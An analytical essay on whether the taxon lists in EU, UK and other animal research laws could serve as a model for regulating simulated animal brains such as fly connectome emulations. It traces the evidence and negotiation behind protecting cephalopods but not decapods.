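# Animal research law's species lines as a model for rules on simulated brains

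## Background: protected animals and simulated brains

Animal research law governs what scientists may do to living animals in experiments. A typical statute lists the groups of animals it protects, and an experimenter who works on any other animal needs no licence under it. The species line is the boundary between the protected groups and the rest. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the law protects all vertebrates and excludes nearly all invertebrates, though legislators have moved the line as evidence about octopuses and crabs emerged.

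Neuroscientists have begun to build software models of animal nervous systems, neuron by neuron, from maps of real brains. Nobody has shown that such a model can feel anything. But the models are getting better, and if one could ever suffer, its makers could copy it and run it again as often as they liked. A regulator who wants a rule in place before then has to decide what should trigger it. One ready-made option is a list of animals, as in animal law.

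### Sentience and nociception

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), a London School of Economics (LSE) report for the UK government, lists pain, hunger, boredom, warmth and joy as examples. A being can have feelings without reflecting on them. The UK's Animal Welfare Committee had earlier used a narrower definition, limited to pain, distress or harm. Birch and colleagues kept the wider definition but concentrated on unpleasant feelings because welfare law gives them special weight.

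Nociception is the detection of harmful stimuli by a nervous system, and it can happen without any feeling. When someone touches a hot stove, receptors in the skin respond to the heat and a reflex starts to pull the hand away before the person feels pain, so the pain cannot have started the movement. An animal that jerks away from heat has therefore shown little more than that it detects heat. The same caution applies to software. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) reports that a simulated fly's legs resist a push, which is a finding about reflexes.

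It is hard to say what would count as better evidence because nobody can observe a feeling directly. Unlike people, other mammals can't describe what, if anything, they feel, but they share with us the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain most closely linked to experience. Birds have a structure with similar connections. The comparison is weaker for fish and weaker still for invertebrates, whose ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago. Birch and colleagues therefore combined anatomy with behaviour in a list of eight criteria. They conceded that any set of outward signs could in principle occur without sentience. This rules out certainty, but people can still act on a serious risk.

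### The protected groups

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) applies to live non-human vertebrates and live cephalopods. The UK Parliament's *Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986*, which governs animal experiments in Britain, protects the same two groups. The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* also counts decapod crustaceans, such as lobsters, as "animals", but it does not regulate laboratories. It set up a committee that reports on whether government policy has paid due regard to animal welfare. Lobsters are therefore still not "protected animals" under the 1986 Act.

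Cephalopods are a class of molluscs, the group that also includes snails and clams. The class has about 750 species, including octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses. Decapods are an order of crustaceans with about 15,000 species, including crabs, lobsters, crayfish and true shrimps. Together they have more than twice as many species as mammals, as the LSE team pointed out in The Conversation, and scientists have never studied most of these cephalopods and decapods in detail. The term "species line" is slightly misleading, because the laws name whole taxa (named groups in biological classification) and cover every species in them.

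None of the three laws covers insects, spiders, snails or worms. These groups include the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* and the roundworm *C. elegans*, the two animals whose nervous systems researchers have mapped most completely.

The three laws also don't cover a program, whatever brain its makers copied, because they apply to animals, and the two that deal with experiments apply only to live ones. The existing species lines can serve as a model for a new rule on simulated brains, but no court could simply extend them to cover programs.

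### Making a brain emulation

Building a simulated brain begins with a source animal, whose brain the software will copy. Technicians stain the animal's nervous system with heavy metals, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Image-recognition software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. These corrections took 33 person-years for FlyWire, the first complete map of a fruit fly's brain, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026), a neuroscientist's guide to the recent fly simulations. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and their connections.

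A computer can store the connectome as a very large, mostly empty table, *A*. The entry *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses, or points of contact, that neuron *j* makes onto neuron *i*, with a plus sign if *j* excites its targets and a minus sign if *j* inhibits them.

The table says who connects to whom but gives no account of what a neuron does with its input, so the next step is to assign each neuron a rule. The common choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule. Each model neuron has a voltage, which drifts back towards a resting value when nothing happens. Signals from other neurons push it up or down. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, its voltage resets, and the spike goes out to every neuron it contacts. In the simplest version, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron gets the same threshold and the same rate of leak. The strength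 of the connection from *j* to *i* is then just

*strength<sub>ij</sub>* = *w* × *A<sub>ij</sub>*

where *w* is one constant for the entire brain. In his model of a female fly Muñoz Arias set *w* at 0.275 millivolts, so a neuron with 20 excitatory synapses onto another acts on it with a strength of 5.5 millivolts. He did not measure that constant in a fly. He chose the largest value that kept the network's activity selective.

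A computer runs the network by updating all the voltages in very small time steps and passing the spikes along. The builders need to connect the network to a body for it to produce behaviour. The body's sensors send signals to the model's sensory neurons, the model's motor neurons drive motors or simulated muscles, and the body's movements change what the sensors detect next.

A simulated brain can be given a physical body. OpenWorm, which began in 2011, aims to emulate all 302 neurons of *C. elegans*, and in 2014 its members put an early attempt into a Lego robot. Birch (2024) reports in *The Edge of Sentience* that the robot had sonar in place of the worm's sense of touch and electric motors in place of its muscles. Stimulating its nose made it stop, and stimulating its food sensor made it move forward, although nobody had programmed either response.

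The body is now more often virtual and runs in a physics simulator. Part of the appeal is that researchers can avoid the limits on animal work. *The embodied brain* (2026), a survey of such models, mentions experimenters who cut a simulated spinal cord, a procedure that is ethically constrained in live animals.

Mineault lists features that a connectome leaves out, including the exact strength of each synapse, its delay and the electrical properties of individual neurons. Birch adds the way connections change with experience, and gives an example of processing inside a single cell. When *C. elegans* steers towards a smell, one part of a neuron tracks which way the head is swinging, another part registers how strong the smell is, and the neuron combines the two. A model that treats each neuron as a single point with a single voltage cannot represent this.

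For these reasons, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) starts its own method earlier, with recordings of active neurons in living animals. Modellers can use these recordings to adjust the rules and check the finished model. As of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer's style very well, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's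 brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

The term "simulated brain" covers everything from faithful emulations to models too crude to count as emulations. These models differ in fidelity, which is how much of the source brain's structure and working they reproduce. Current fly models fall somewhere in the middle because they copy a real fly's wiring but give all the neurons much the same rule. Others have much lower fidelity. Some of the fly demonstrations that spread online in September 2026 relied on a separately trained controller, and Mineault judged that the connectome was irrelevant in those.

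### Tripwires and the appeal of species

A tripwire is a rule fixed in advance that names an event in emulation work and the response it requires, such as a review, a licence, a pause or a ban. Birch proposes similar rules for neural organoids, which are small, lab-grown clusters of human brain tissue. If an organoid develops a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, the response would be ethical review of research on it or, possibly, a ban on making organoids of that type. Birch puts these proposals forward for public debate.

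A tripwire can fail through either its triggering event or its response. If nobody can tell whether the event has happened, the response never follows. If the event is clear but the response is disproportionate, the rule does harm each time it is triggered. For example, a ban on every model of a worm's 302 neurons would stop a lot of harmless research, while a registration form would be too weak a response to an emulated mouse that guarded its wounds.

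Species look attractive as events because they seem to solve the first of these problems. Everyone involved knows which animal the connectome came from, and an inspector could establish it without any theory of consciousness. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, describes the field's plan as working through animals with simpler brains on the way to the human one, so each new animal makes a natural checkpoint. The law has also already put animals in a rough order. The European directive requires scientists to prefer the animals with the lowest capacity for suffering, restricts experiments on monkeys more tightly than those on mice, and almost entirely forbids experiments on great apes. Legislators could quickly draft rules for emulations by applying the same order to the animals being emulated.

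The draft would not address flies, though, which are what people are simulating. After a male fly's connectome was released in September 2026, hobbyists published hundreds of demonstrations. These gave the writer Matt Webb "a nagging feeling of wrongness", even though he thinks the simulated fly is unlikely to be sentient (Webb 2026, *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*).

Unease of that sort is difficult to turn into a rule, but Birch's term "sentience candidate" is an attempt. A system is a sentience candidate if the evidence implies "a realistic possibility of sentience" that policymakers could not responsibly ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough to let them identify welfare risks and design precautions. A system that falls short, but could plausibly become a candidate with further research, is an "investigation priority". As Birch (2025) explains in *Précis of The Edge of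 Sentience*, the question for policy is then whether a system is a candidate, a priority or neither, rather than whether it is sentient. People who disagree about consciousness may still be able to agree on that. On Birch's account, it is reckless or negligent to create risks of suffering for a candidate without considering what precautions would be proportionate. Candidate status doesn't establish that the system feels anything, and it doesn't dictate a particular precaution.

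Birch counts all adult vertebrates as sentience candidates, along with most cephalopods, many decapods and adult insects. His list is wider than the legal ones and includes the fruit fly. He classes *C. elegans* as an investigation priority. He also counts a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, a fish or a mouse as a candidate if it reproduces the behaviour that made the living animal a candidate.

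That condition separates two things that the statutes combine, the list of protected taxa and the research findings about particular animals, such as the finding that injured octopuses learn to prefer a chamber where a local anaesthetic is available. A regulator could adopt the list and ask only which animal a simulated brain came from, or she could set the list aside and look for the same kinds of behaviour in the software. Perhaps only one of these approaches works, or perhaps neither does, because both depend on facts about living animals that are not true of a program.

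## What the law requires once an animal is covered

Suppose a laboratory in Lyon wants to emulate a mouse. Its scientists plan to open the mouse's skull under anaesthetic, fit a small glass window and film its neurons through a microscope for several weeks while it runs on a wheel. Then they will kill it, slice its brain and map the connections. A mouse is a vertebrate, so the European Union's directive covers it. The scientists therefore need permission for the project, which involves several steps that a colleague who works on fruit flies can skip. A French authority grants the permission, because a directive binds governments, which then write its requirements into national law.

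### From a needle to a licence

The law requires a licence for any "procedure", which means any scientific or educational use of a covered animal that may cause it at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as a properly inserted needle. Keeping a sociable rat on its own can count, even without surgery, but watching it in its usual cage would not. An experiment still needs a licence if anaesthetic removes all the pain, so the Lyon team needs one even if it sedates the mouse.

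The team's purpose must be one of seven the law allows. Basic research is one of them, so wanting to understand how a mouse's brain works is enough. The laboratory needs its own authorisation, trained staff, a designated veterinarian and an internal welfare body that advises on care and follows each project. Each year, inspectors must visit at least a third of laboratories and every laboratory that uses monkeys.

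The project then needs a separate authorisation. The scientists submit a proposal, a summary for the public and details such as the number of mice, the painkillers and the method of killing. The authority has 40 working days to decide, or 55 if the project is complex, and can't approve the project without a favourable evaluation. The evaluation centres on a harm-benefit analysis, in which the evaluators judge whether the expected outcome justifies the animals' suffering, "taking into account ethical considerations". The directive has no formula for this judgement. It requires impartiality and expertise in the science, the experimental design and the care of the species, but two competent panels could still disagree about whether a better model of the mouse brain is worth the suffering of forty mice.

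The evaluators have more guidance when they estimate the harm, because they must place every procedure in one of four severity classes. "Non-recovery" means that the animal is under general anaesthetic throughout and never wakes up. The others are mild, moderate and severe, and an annex gives examples of each. Forty-eight hours without food is moderate for an adult rat. Inescapable electric shocks and forced swimming to exhaustion are severe. Opening a skull under anaesthetic, with painkillers afterwards, is moderate, so the Lyon project would probably be classed as moderate. The class depends on the worst effects that any individual animal is likely to experience after the scientists have done what they can to reduce them. A procedure that would cause agony in one mouse in ten is therefore severe, even if the other nine are comfortable.

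Three duties, known as the three Rs, apply throughout. Replacement means using a method without live animals wherever a scientifically satisfactory one exists. Reduction means using as few animals as the aim allows, and refinement means causing each animal as little suffering as possible. In Lyon, the evaluators might ask whether recordings from an earlier project would do, or whether twenty mice would give a clear enough result.

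An authorisation lasts five years at most, and the scientists need a new evaluation if a change to the project could make things worse for the animals. When a procedure ends, a veterinarian or another competent person decides whether the animal should live. An animal that is likely to remain in moderate or severe pain must be killed. After every project that involves monkeys or severe procedures, the authority must also assess how much the animals suffered and whether the scientists achieved their aims.

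In Britain, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 imposes similar duties. The University of Nottingham's *Animal Research at Nottingham* describes a "triple licensing system" enforced by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The experimenter, the project and the place each need a licence.

### Bans and their exceptions

The directive bans scientists from using great apes and from causing any covered animal severe suffering that is likely to last and that they can't relieve. They may not normally use stray pets or animals from the wild. They may use monkeys only for basic research, work on serious human diseases, and a few other purposes, and only if no other kind of animal would do.

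Even the strictest of these bans has an exception. A government can temporarily allow experiments on great apes if it has good grounds to think them essential, either to preserve the species or to deal with an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease. It must tell the European Commission at once, and the Commission then either authorises the measure for a fixed time or makes the government revoke it. A government can use a similar procedure to allow experiments that cause severe and lasting suffering.

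An inspector can enforce the first ban by establishing that an animal is a chimpanzee. The second ban applies to zebrafish as well as monkeys, but someone has to predict how much the animal will suffer before the ban can be applied. A regulator could copy the first ban for simulated brains now, but copying the second would require some way of estimating how badly a program suffers. The needle threshold, the severity classes and the harm side of the harm-benefit analysis would require the same kind of estimate.

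Legislators have covered a group of animals before anyone knew how to treat them properly. The directive has included cephalopods since 2010, but there was too little evidence at the time to set rules for housing or killing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2024/1262* (2024). Those rules apply only from 4 December 2026, leaving laboratories to rely until then on the general duties and their own judgement. They require at least 2,500 square centimetres of water surface, the area of a square with half-metre sides, for a cuttlefish more than 12 centimetres long. Powell, Agnalt and Heasman (2024) point out in *Considerations for implementing regulation of decapods in science* that legislators wrote much of the existing law for land vertebrates, which creates a related difficulty with crustaceans. Such gaps make a licensing system worse, but the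 European Union still started one for octopuses.

### Recognition under the Sentience Act

The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 gives a lobster in a British laboratory none of this protection, because it imposes duties only on ministers. The Act set up the Animal Sentience Committee, which can report on any central government policy and whose members are appointed by the environment secretary.

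A minister must respond in Parliament to a report from the Animal Sentience Committee within three months, not counting time when Parliament is away. The Act can compel little more than this response, and the minister doesn't have to follow the report. According to the official notes on the Act, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, animal welfare need not take precedence over other considerations, and the committee's recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The committee reviewed the law on glue traps in March 2026, and the UK government replied that September in *Government response to Animal Sentience Committee* (2026).

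The Animal Sentience Committee has complained that British rules define "animal" in different ways. Its *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* (8 January 2026, updated in April) compared ten sets of rules. The table applies six of their definitions to three animals.

| Law | Octopus | Lobster | Fruit fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | yes | yes | no |
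| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | yes | no | no |
| Animal Welfare Act 2006 (cruelty and care) | no | no | no |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | no | no | no |
| Veterinary Medicines Regulations | yes | yes | yes |
| Zoo Licensing Act 1981 | yes | yes | yes |

The veterinary law of 1966 probably leaves out fish and frogs as well. Zoo licensing rules, however, define an animal as any multicellular organism other than a plant or a fungus. In its first version, sent to members of Parliament in February, the committee wrongly stated that the slaughter rules left out cephalopods and decapods. In the April version, it acknowledges that those rules do refer to invertebrates but give no guidance on how to kill them humanely.

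The 1986 Act leaves out decapods, so a scientist can perform a painful experiment on a lobster without a project licence, a personal licence, a harm-benefit assessment or any training in how to care for it. The committee calls the discrepancies "unjustifiable on scientific grounds" and wants every law that protects animals from suffering to use the definition in the Sentience Act. That seems right for the 1986 Act, which exists to limit suffering, but less obviously right for laws with other aims, such as protecting the public from dangerous pets. The committee sensibly leaves those off its list of laws to amend.

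### The government's response

The government has not formally responded, and it doesn't have to. Anna Meredith and Penny Hawkins (2026) wrote the text as an opinion. The committee's chair, Michael Seals, explained in the covering letter that it "does not constitute a formal report that requires a government response".

The government has moved slowly on decapods in laboratories. The Home Office's *Call for evidence* (2023) asked people who use decapods in science for information that might help it decide whether to regulate. *Shellfish* (Jarvis, 2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, left the matter with the environment department, Defra, which was still gathering evidence. The clearest statement so far is *Regulation of decapods* (Reynolds, 2026), a Home Office letter of 6 March to the committee that advises on animal experiments. It sets out a "phased approach" but gives no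 dates. Laboratories will first adopt voluntary, industry-led welfare standards, with voluntary reporting and some training. Officials will then fill gaps in the guidance. Ministers will consider bringing decapods under the 1986 Act only after that.

The mismatch remained in late November, when 126 academics and professionals wrote to ministers about it. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, reproduces their letter, in which they also point out that there is no standing process for deciding when new evidence about a group of animals should lead to a formal review.

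In 2022 the UK Parliament accepted the evidence that decapods, such as lobsters, are sentient. More than four years later, the results are a plan for voluntary standards and a committee that can comment on policy. This is a discouraging precedent for rules on simulated brains. If lawmakers recognised some kind of emulation as sentient and did nothing else, its makers could carry on as before.

### Lines in other countries

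The main line between covered and uncovered species in United States federal law has little to do with evidence about what animals feel. The Animal Welfare Act, as published on the government site govinfo, names dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and lets the agriculture secretary add other warm-blooded animals. It excludes birds, rats and mice bred for research. The Act therefore covers laboratory hamsters but not laboratory mice, though few people would say that hamsters feel more pain. A regulator who copied this line into rules on simulated brains would exempt simulated mice.

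A second set of American rules, the Public Health Service policy, applies to research with public health funding. It covers any "live, vertebrate animal" (quoted by West Virginia University), which includes mice but not octopuses. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, expects laboratories to treat all animals humanely, and in 2023 it asked for comments on draft guidance for cephalopods such as octopuses. Congress later encouraged it to include cephalopods in the policy's definition of "animal". On 1 September 2026, Senator Booker's office (2026) sent a letter in which two senators asked why the final guidance had still not appeared. In *Octopuses Not Recognized As Animals According To Welfare Act Dictating Lab Treatment* (2021), a fellow at Harvard's Animal Law & Policy Clinic explained that, in practice, American law doesn't require laboratories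 to give octopuses painkillers or veterinary care around surgery.

Some countries protect more kinds of animals than the European Union does. Switzerland's Animal Welfare Act protects vertebrates and lets the government add invertebrates, and the government has added cephalopods and crustaceans such as lobsters. New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act 1999 covers octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and crayfish as well as vertebrates, and an ethics committee must approve experiments on them.

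Norway's Animal Welfare Act of 2009 names an insect, the honey bee, but it is a general law on the treatment of animals. According to Norecopa's page *EU Directive 2010/63/EU*, Norway took most of its rules on experiments from the European directive in 2015 and 2016. The directive does not cover bees, so its licensing rules do not apply to them. No country in this comparison names the fruit fly in its rules on experiments.

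### Whether the wording reaches software

Nobody wrote these definitions with software in mind, but they might still be broad enough for a minister to extend to it, and some look broad at first sight.

The directive and the 1986 Act protect only living animals, and the 1986 Act adds a test for when life ends. An animal is alive until its circulation stops permanently or its brain is destroyed. A simulated mouse has no circulation. The original mouse doesn't live on in the software under this test, because technicians destroyed its brain when they cut it into slices. Making a connectome this way therefore ends the animal's protection under the 1986 Act, if the animal wasn't already dead.

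The term "vertebrate" is no more likely to cover a simulated brain. British law defines a vertebrate as any animal of the sub-phylum Vertebrata, a branch of the phylum Chordata. Biologists assign organisms to these groups by descent, and a simulated brain has no biological ancestors, however closely it copies an animal's brain.

Under the 1986 Act, a minister can extend the list of covered animals to "any description of invertebrates other than cephalopods" by order, without a new Act of Parliament. The power excludes cephalopods because *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012) had just added them to the Act itself. The Sentience Act contains a similar power over "invertebrates of any description", though both Houses of the UK Parliament have to approve its use.

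A lawyer could argue that the 1986 Act allows software to be covered. The Act defines an invertebrate as any animal outside the Vertebrata, which is broad enough to include sponges, and a simulated fly is outside the Vertebrata. The power to extend the list doesn't repeat the word "living". So if a court were willing to treat a working copy of an animal's brain as a kind of animal, a minister could add "simulated insects" to the list.

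The definition of an invertebrate covers "any *animal*" outside the sub-phylum, so this argument works only if a program is an animal. Nothing in either Act suggests that Parliament meant anything except organisms. The 1986 Act also covers foetuses, larvae and the stages at which protection begins, none of which makes sense for a program. The argument would also have the strange result that an emulated mouse is legally an invertebrate, since it too would be outside the Vertebrata. British courts can strike down an order that goes beyond the power Parliament gave, and this one would be easy to challenge.

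Similar wording limits other countries' powers to extend coverage. New Zealand's government can add any other member of "the animal kingdom", and the American agriculture secretary can add any other "warm-blooded animal". These terms exclude programs, even though the American definition covers animals "live or dead". In the European Union, the Commission can update most of the directive's annexes, as it did for cuttlefish tanks, but it can't change the article that lists the protected animals. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to amend that article.

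Bringing software under any of these laws would therefore take new legislation. Without it, the closest a British minister could come is adding insects to the 1986 Act, which would protect the live flies that scientists use to build and check their models, but not the models themselves.

Some weaker tools need no statute. The Home Office is endorsing voluntary standards for lobsters and could do the same for emulations. Funders can attach conditions to their grants, and Congress has asked an agency to change the definition of "animal" in one such set of conditions, the Public Health Service policy. But grant conditions bind only people who want the grant, and the hobbyists who simulated flies needed only a computer and a connectome that anyone could download.

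### Simulation as the approved alternative

The directive deals with simulations in one way, as possible replacements for live animals. Its preamble sets "full replacement" of experiments on live animals as the final goal, and governments and the Commission must contribute to developing and testing alternatives. Scientists may not carry out a procedure if European law already recognises another method that would give the same result without a live animal. No simulated brain is recognised in this way today, but one that predicted a mouse's response to a drug well enough might be.

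The law's preference for replacing animals with simulations is sound at present. A rat's pain is close to certain and a simulated fly's suffering is speculative, so anyone who can replace the first with the second should. But a simulation becomes a more useful replacement as it reproduces more of what happens in the animal, including what happens when the animal is in pain. A very faithful emulation would therefore be the most attractive substitute, and also the one most likely to suffer if software can suffer at all. The law would push scientists towards using it, and no step in the licensing process would require anyone to consider its welfare.

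When the French authority weighs the Lyon project's harm against its benefit, it counts the harm to the mice, and it counts the emulation only as part of the expected benefit. The emulation also helps the scientists meet the duty of reduction, because a team that can simulate one mouse's brain a million times needs fewer mice. An experimenter who later simulates inescapable shocks in the software needs no permission, though the same shocks would put an experiment on a living animal in the severe class.

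The law protects the mouse while scientists are using it. Surgery to record from its living brain normally needs a licence. Scientists who want only the wiring diagram can kill the mouse solely for its tissue, which is not a procedure under the directive and so needs no project authorisation. A competent person must still do the killing, with as little suffering as possible. The directive stops applying once the mouse is dead and places no conditions on the map of its brain.

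Scientists don't need a licence to record from a fruit fly, kill it, slice it, and then publish its connectome for others to simulate.

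## How the cephalopod line was set

Until 1993, British law gave the octopus no more protection in laboratories than the fruit fly. *Cephalopods in neuroscience* (Fiorito, Affuso and colleagues, 2014) points out that Britain had regulated animal experiments since 1876, Germany since 1883 and Denmark since 1891, but only for vertebrates. Anyone who wanted to add an invertebrate to the law needed a way to argue that it could feel pain. Two British writers on research ethics had published a way to do this in 1991.

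### Seven signs of pain

Jane Smith and Kenneth Boyd edited *Lives in the Balance* (1991), the report of a working party on the ethics of animal experiments. Its criteria for judging whether an animal can feel pain come to seven signs:

1. The animal has nociceptors, receptors that respond to harmful stimuli, in useful places on or in its body.
2. It has higher brain centres that bring information together, especially a structure comparable to the human cerebral cortex.
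3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those higher centres.
4. Its nervous system has receptors for opioids, the family of chemicals that includes morphine and the body's own painkillers.
5. Painkillers change its response to something that would hurt a person.
6. Its response serves the same purpose as a person's would, which is to avoid or limit damage to the body.
7. The response persists, the animal is unwilling to go through the experience again, and it learns to associate harmless events with harmful ones.

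The first three signs concern the structure of the nervous system. Nociceptors alone are evidence only of nociception, so Smith and Boyd also looked for a pathway from them to a part of the brain where a feeling might arise. Opioid receptors and responses to painkillers suggest that an animal has pain to relieve, though a painkiller can also dampen a reflex. A reflex could also explain the sixth sign, but it can't easily explain why an animal stays away the next day from the place where it got hurt, so the seventh sign is one of the more persuasive.

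Smith and Boyd wrote the list with vertebrates in mind, using human pain as the standard of comparison and the human cortex as the model of a higher brain centre. An octopus has no cortex, and most of its neurons are in its arms. Anyone applying the second criterion to an octopus therefore has to decide whether the lobes it uses for learning are comparable enough to the human cortex, and the criterion offers little help.

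### The octopus and the benefit of the doubt

In 1993 the UK government added one invertebrate, the common octopus (*Octopus vulgaris*), to the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986. Its advisers on the Animal Procedures Committee had found the evidence inconclusive and recommended giving the octopus the benefit of the doubt.

In a criminal court, that phrase means that the prosecution has to prove its case. Here it worked against the scientists, who could no longer experiment without a licence even though nobody had proved that an octopus feels pain.

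The Animal Procedures Committee set out this reasoning more fully in 2009, in evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. It argued that all animal protection law gives animals the benefit of the doubt to some extent, because nobody can write definitive criteria for suffering. It had considered a list of criteria much like Smith and Boyd's and noted that most vertebrates and many invertebrates meet them. So either those invertebrates can feel pain, or some of the criteria are wrong or insufficient. The committee added that faulty criteria would also cast doubt on whether many other animals suffer.

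That last step is slightly hasty, because a sceptic could trust the criteria in mice, whose brains are more like ours, and still doubt them in octopuses. But the committee didn't need to refute the sceptic, because it was asking how far the law should go when the evidence leaves room for doubt. It wanted legislators to weigh the consequences of leaving out animals that can suffer against those of including animals that can't.

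Including the octopus placed almost no burden on researchers in Britain. Fiorito and colleagues report that nobody conducted a study under the octopus rule, and Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2013), in *Cephalopod research and EU Directive 2010/63/EU*, found no reported use. The rule named only one species, so a laboratory could work without a licence on the curled octopus, *Eledone cirrhosa*, which is among the cephalopods that European scientists use most. A rule on simulated brains that named only *Drosophila melanogaster* would leave a similar gap, although a team would need a connectome of another fly species before switching to it.

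### EFSA's opinion

The European Union's first law on animal experiments, from 1986, covered only vertebrates. When the European Commission set out to replace that law, it asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises on animal welfare as well as food, whether invertebrates and foetuses could experience pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm. It also asked for advice on humane killing and on which species laboratories should breed specially for research.

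In the *Opinion of the Scientific Panel AHAW* (2005), EFSA's panel on animal health and welfare considered the kinds of signs that Smith and Boyd had listed, such as a pain system and an ability to learn, along with complex behaviour and signs of awareness. It then sorted groups of animals by the strength of the evidence. A group went into the top category if the evidence clearly indicated, "either directly or by analogy" with animals in the same taxonomic group, that its members could experience pain and distress. If there was some evidence but too little for a reasonable assessment, the panel left the question open.

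The panel relied heavily on analogy, counting findings about the common octopus towards protecting the nautilus, whose brain is much simpler. Without analogy, it could have recommended protecting only the few species that somebody had studied closely, a standard that would also exclude most vertebrates.

The panel recommended protection for cephalopods, decapods and cyclostomes (the jawless fish, which are lampreys and hagfish). It did not include insects. According to EFSA, the panel considered only scientific evidence, not ethics, economics, human safety, culture or religion. Its list is therefore the closest example in this history of a line that scientists drew without bargaining.

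### From three groups to one

The European Commission adopted EFSA's list in its proposal of November 2008. The table shows what happened to each group after that.

| Stage | Cephalopods | Decapods | Cyclostomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFSA's opinion, December 2005 | included | included | included |
| Commission's proposal, November 2008 | included | included | included, as invertebrates |
| Parliament's first reading, May 2009 | included | crabs, clawed lobsters and crayfish only | removed from the list of invertebrates |
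| Final directive, September 2010 | included | left out | included, as vertebrates |

The Commission justified covering invertebrates by citing evidence of their "potential ability" to experience pain. Members of the European Parliament's agriculture committee objected that the wording was too general. In a report for the Parliament (2009), they warned that it would cover very large numbers of animals that would gain nothing from regulation. They wanted to delete cyclostomes, citing a "huge bureaucratic impact" and no benefit to welfare.

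The committee treated decapods differently, proposing to keep only Brachyura (true crabs) and Astacidea (clawed lobsters and crayfish) and to drop the rest, including prawns and hermit crabs. It argued that EFSA's panel had attributed complex behaviour, a pain system, considerable learning ability and some awareness only to the large "walking" decapods.

The committee argued from evidence, but selectively. EFSA had recommended protecting decapods as a group and had mentioned prawns by name. The committee accepted the panel's findings on crabs and lobsters but would not extend them by analogy to other decapods. It accepted the same kind of analogy for cephalopods, without requiring separate evidence for the nautilus.

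The full Parliament adopted the narrower list on 5 May 2009. The annex to the European Parliament's *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2009) still includes crabs and lobsters. The Council, which represents the national governments, adopted its position on 3 June 2010. By then crabs and lobsters had been removed, leaving cephalopods as the only invertebrates on the list.

The removal therefore happened during thirteen months of negotiation between the Council and Parliament. The European Parliament's summary of the outcome, *Protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010), describes the Council's changes as "thoroughly negotiated" with Parliament. It covers the main changes, such as those to staff authorisation and severity classes, but not the list of species.

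At least one member of Parliament had wanted this result early on. Parltrack's *24 Amendments of Dominique VLASTO related to 2008/0211(COD)* apparently includes a proposal to cut the list to cephalopods alone. But Parliament voted for a longer list in 2009, and nothing connects Vlasto's amendment to the later deal. The official documents from these stages don't record who asked for crabs and lobsters to be removed, or why.

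In its *Communication from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2010), the European Commission complained that the deal's narrower scope ignored current scientific knowledge about the sentience of a wider range of species, but accepted it "in the spirit of overall compromise". The Commission also counted Parliament's amendment on decapods among those the Council had taken up at least partly, even though that amendment would have protected crabs and lobsters.

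Cyclostomes (lampreys and hagfish) stayed in the directive for a different reason, which was that biologists classify them as vertebrates. The Commission had listed them as invertebrates, but the Animal Procedures Committee thought this doubtful because the Natural History Museum classes both as vertebrates. The final directive also treats them as vertebrates, so Parliament's complaint about bureaucracy no longer mattered.

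### The standard of proof

Recital 8, in the preamble to the European Union's 2010 directive, justifies the inclusion of cephalopods by "scientific evidence of their ability to experience pain, suffering, distress and lasting harm". The Commission's 2008 proposal had included the word "potential", and its removal might lead readers to think that scientists had settled the question in the meantime.

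Jane Smith, who had helped to write the seven criteria, was the lead author of the 2013 guide to the new law, and one of her co-authors worked for the Commission. Smith and colleagues acknowledged clear gaps in the evidence, but added that the decision to include cephalopods was no longer open to debate. In 2014, when the law had already protected cephalopods for a year, Fiorito and colleagues noted that not all researchers around the world accepted that cephalopods can experience pain. They suggested topics for further work, including receptors for harmful stimuli, the nerves linking them to higher brain centres, opioid receptors and the effects of painkillers. These are most of the items on Smith and Boyd's list.

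British and European legislators protected cephalopods because incomplete evidence suggested a serious possibility that they were sentient, though the firm wording of recital 8 hides this. A regulator who refused to act on simulated brains until somebody had proved that one was sentient would be requiring stronger evidence than legislators required for the octopus. She would still need some evidence. The octopus got the benefit of the doubt only because scientists had already found several of the relevant signs of sentience in it.

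### The case for a negotiated line

Fiorito and colleagues attribute the inclusion of cephalopods mainly to the advice of EFSA's scientific panel. That is probably right, but the panel had also recommended including decapods. Something else must explain why they were left out, and negotiation is the obvious candidate.

Such a line isn't necessarily a bad one. EFSA's panel deliberately ignored costs and public attitudes, and legislators can't. The Animal Procedures Committee warned that counting and reporting invertebrates would take money and staff time. It also pointed out that laboratories use some invertebrates in environmental safety tests in place of fish and mammals, so a heavy burden on those animals could make it harder to spare the others. (The committee saw the difficulty with this: if the invertebrates can suffer, they are less clearly a humane substitute.)

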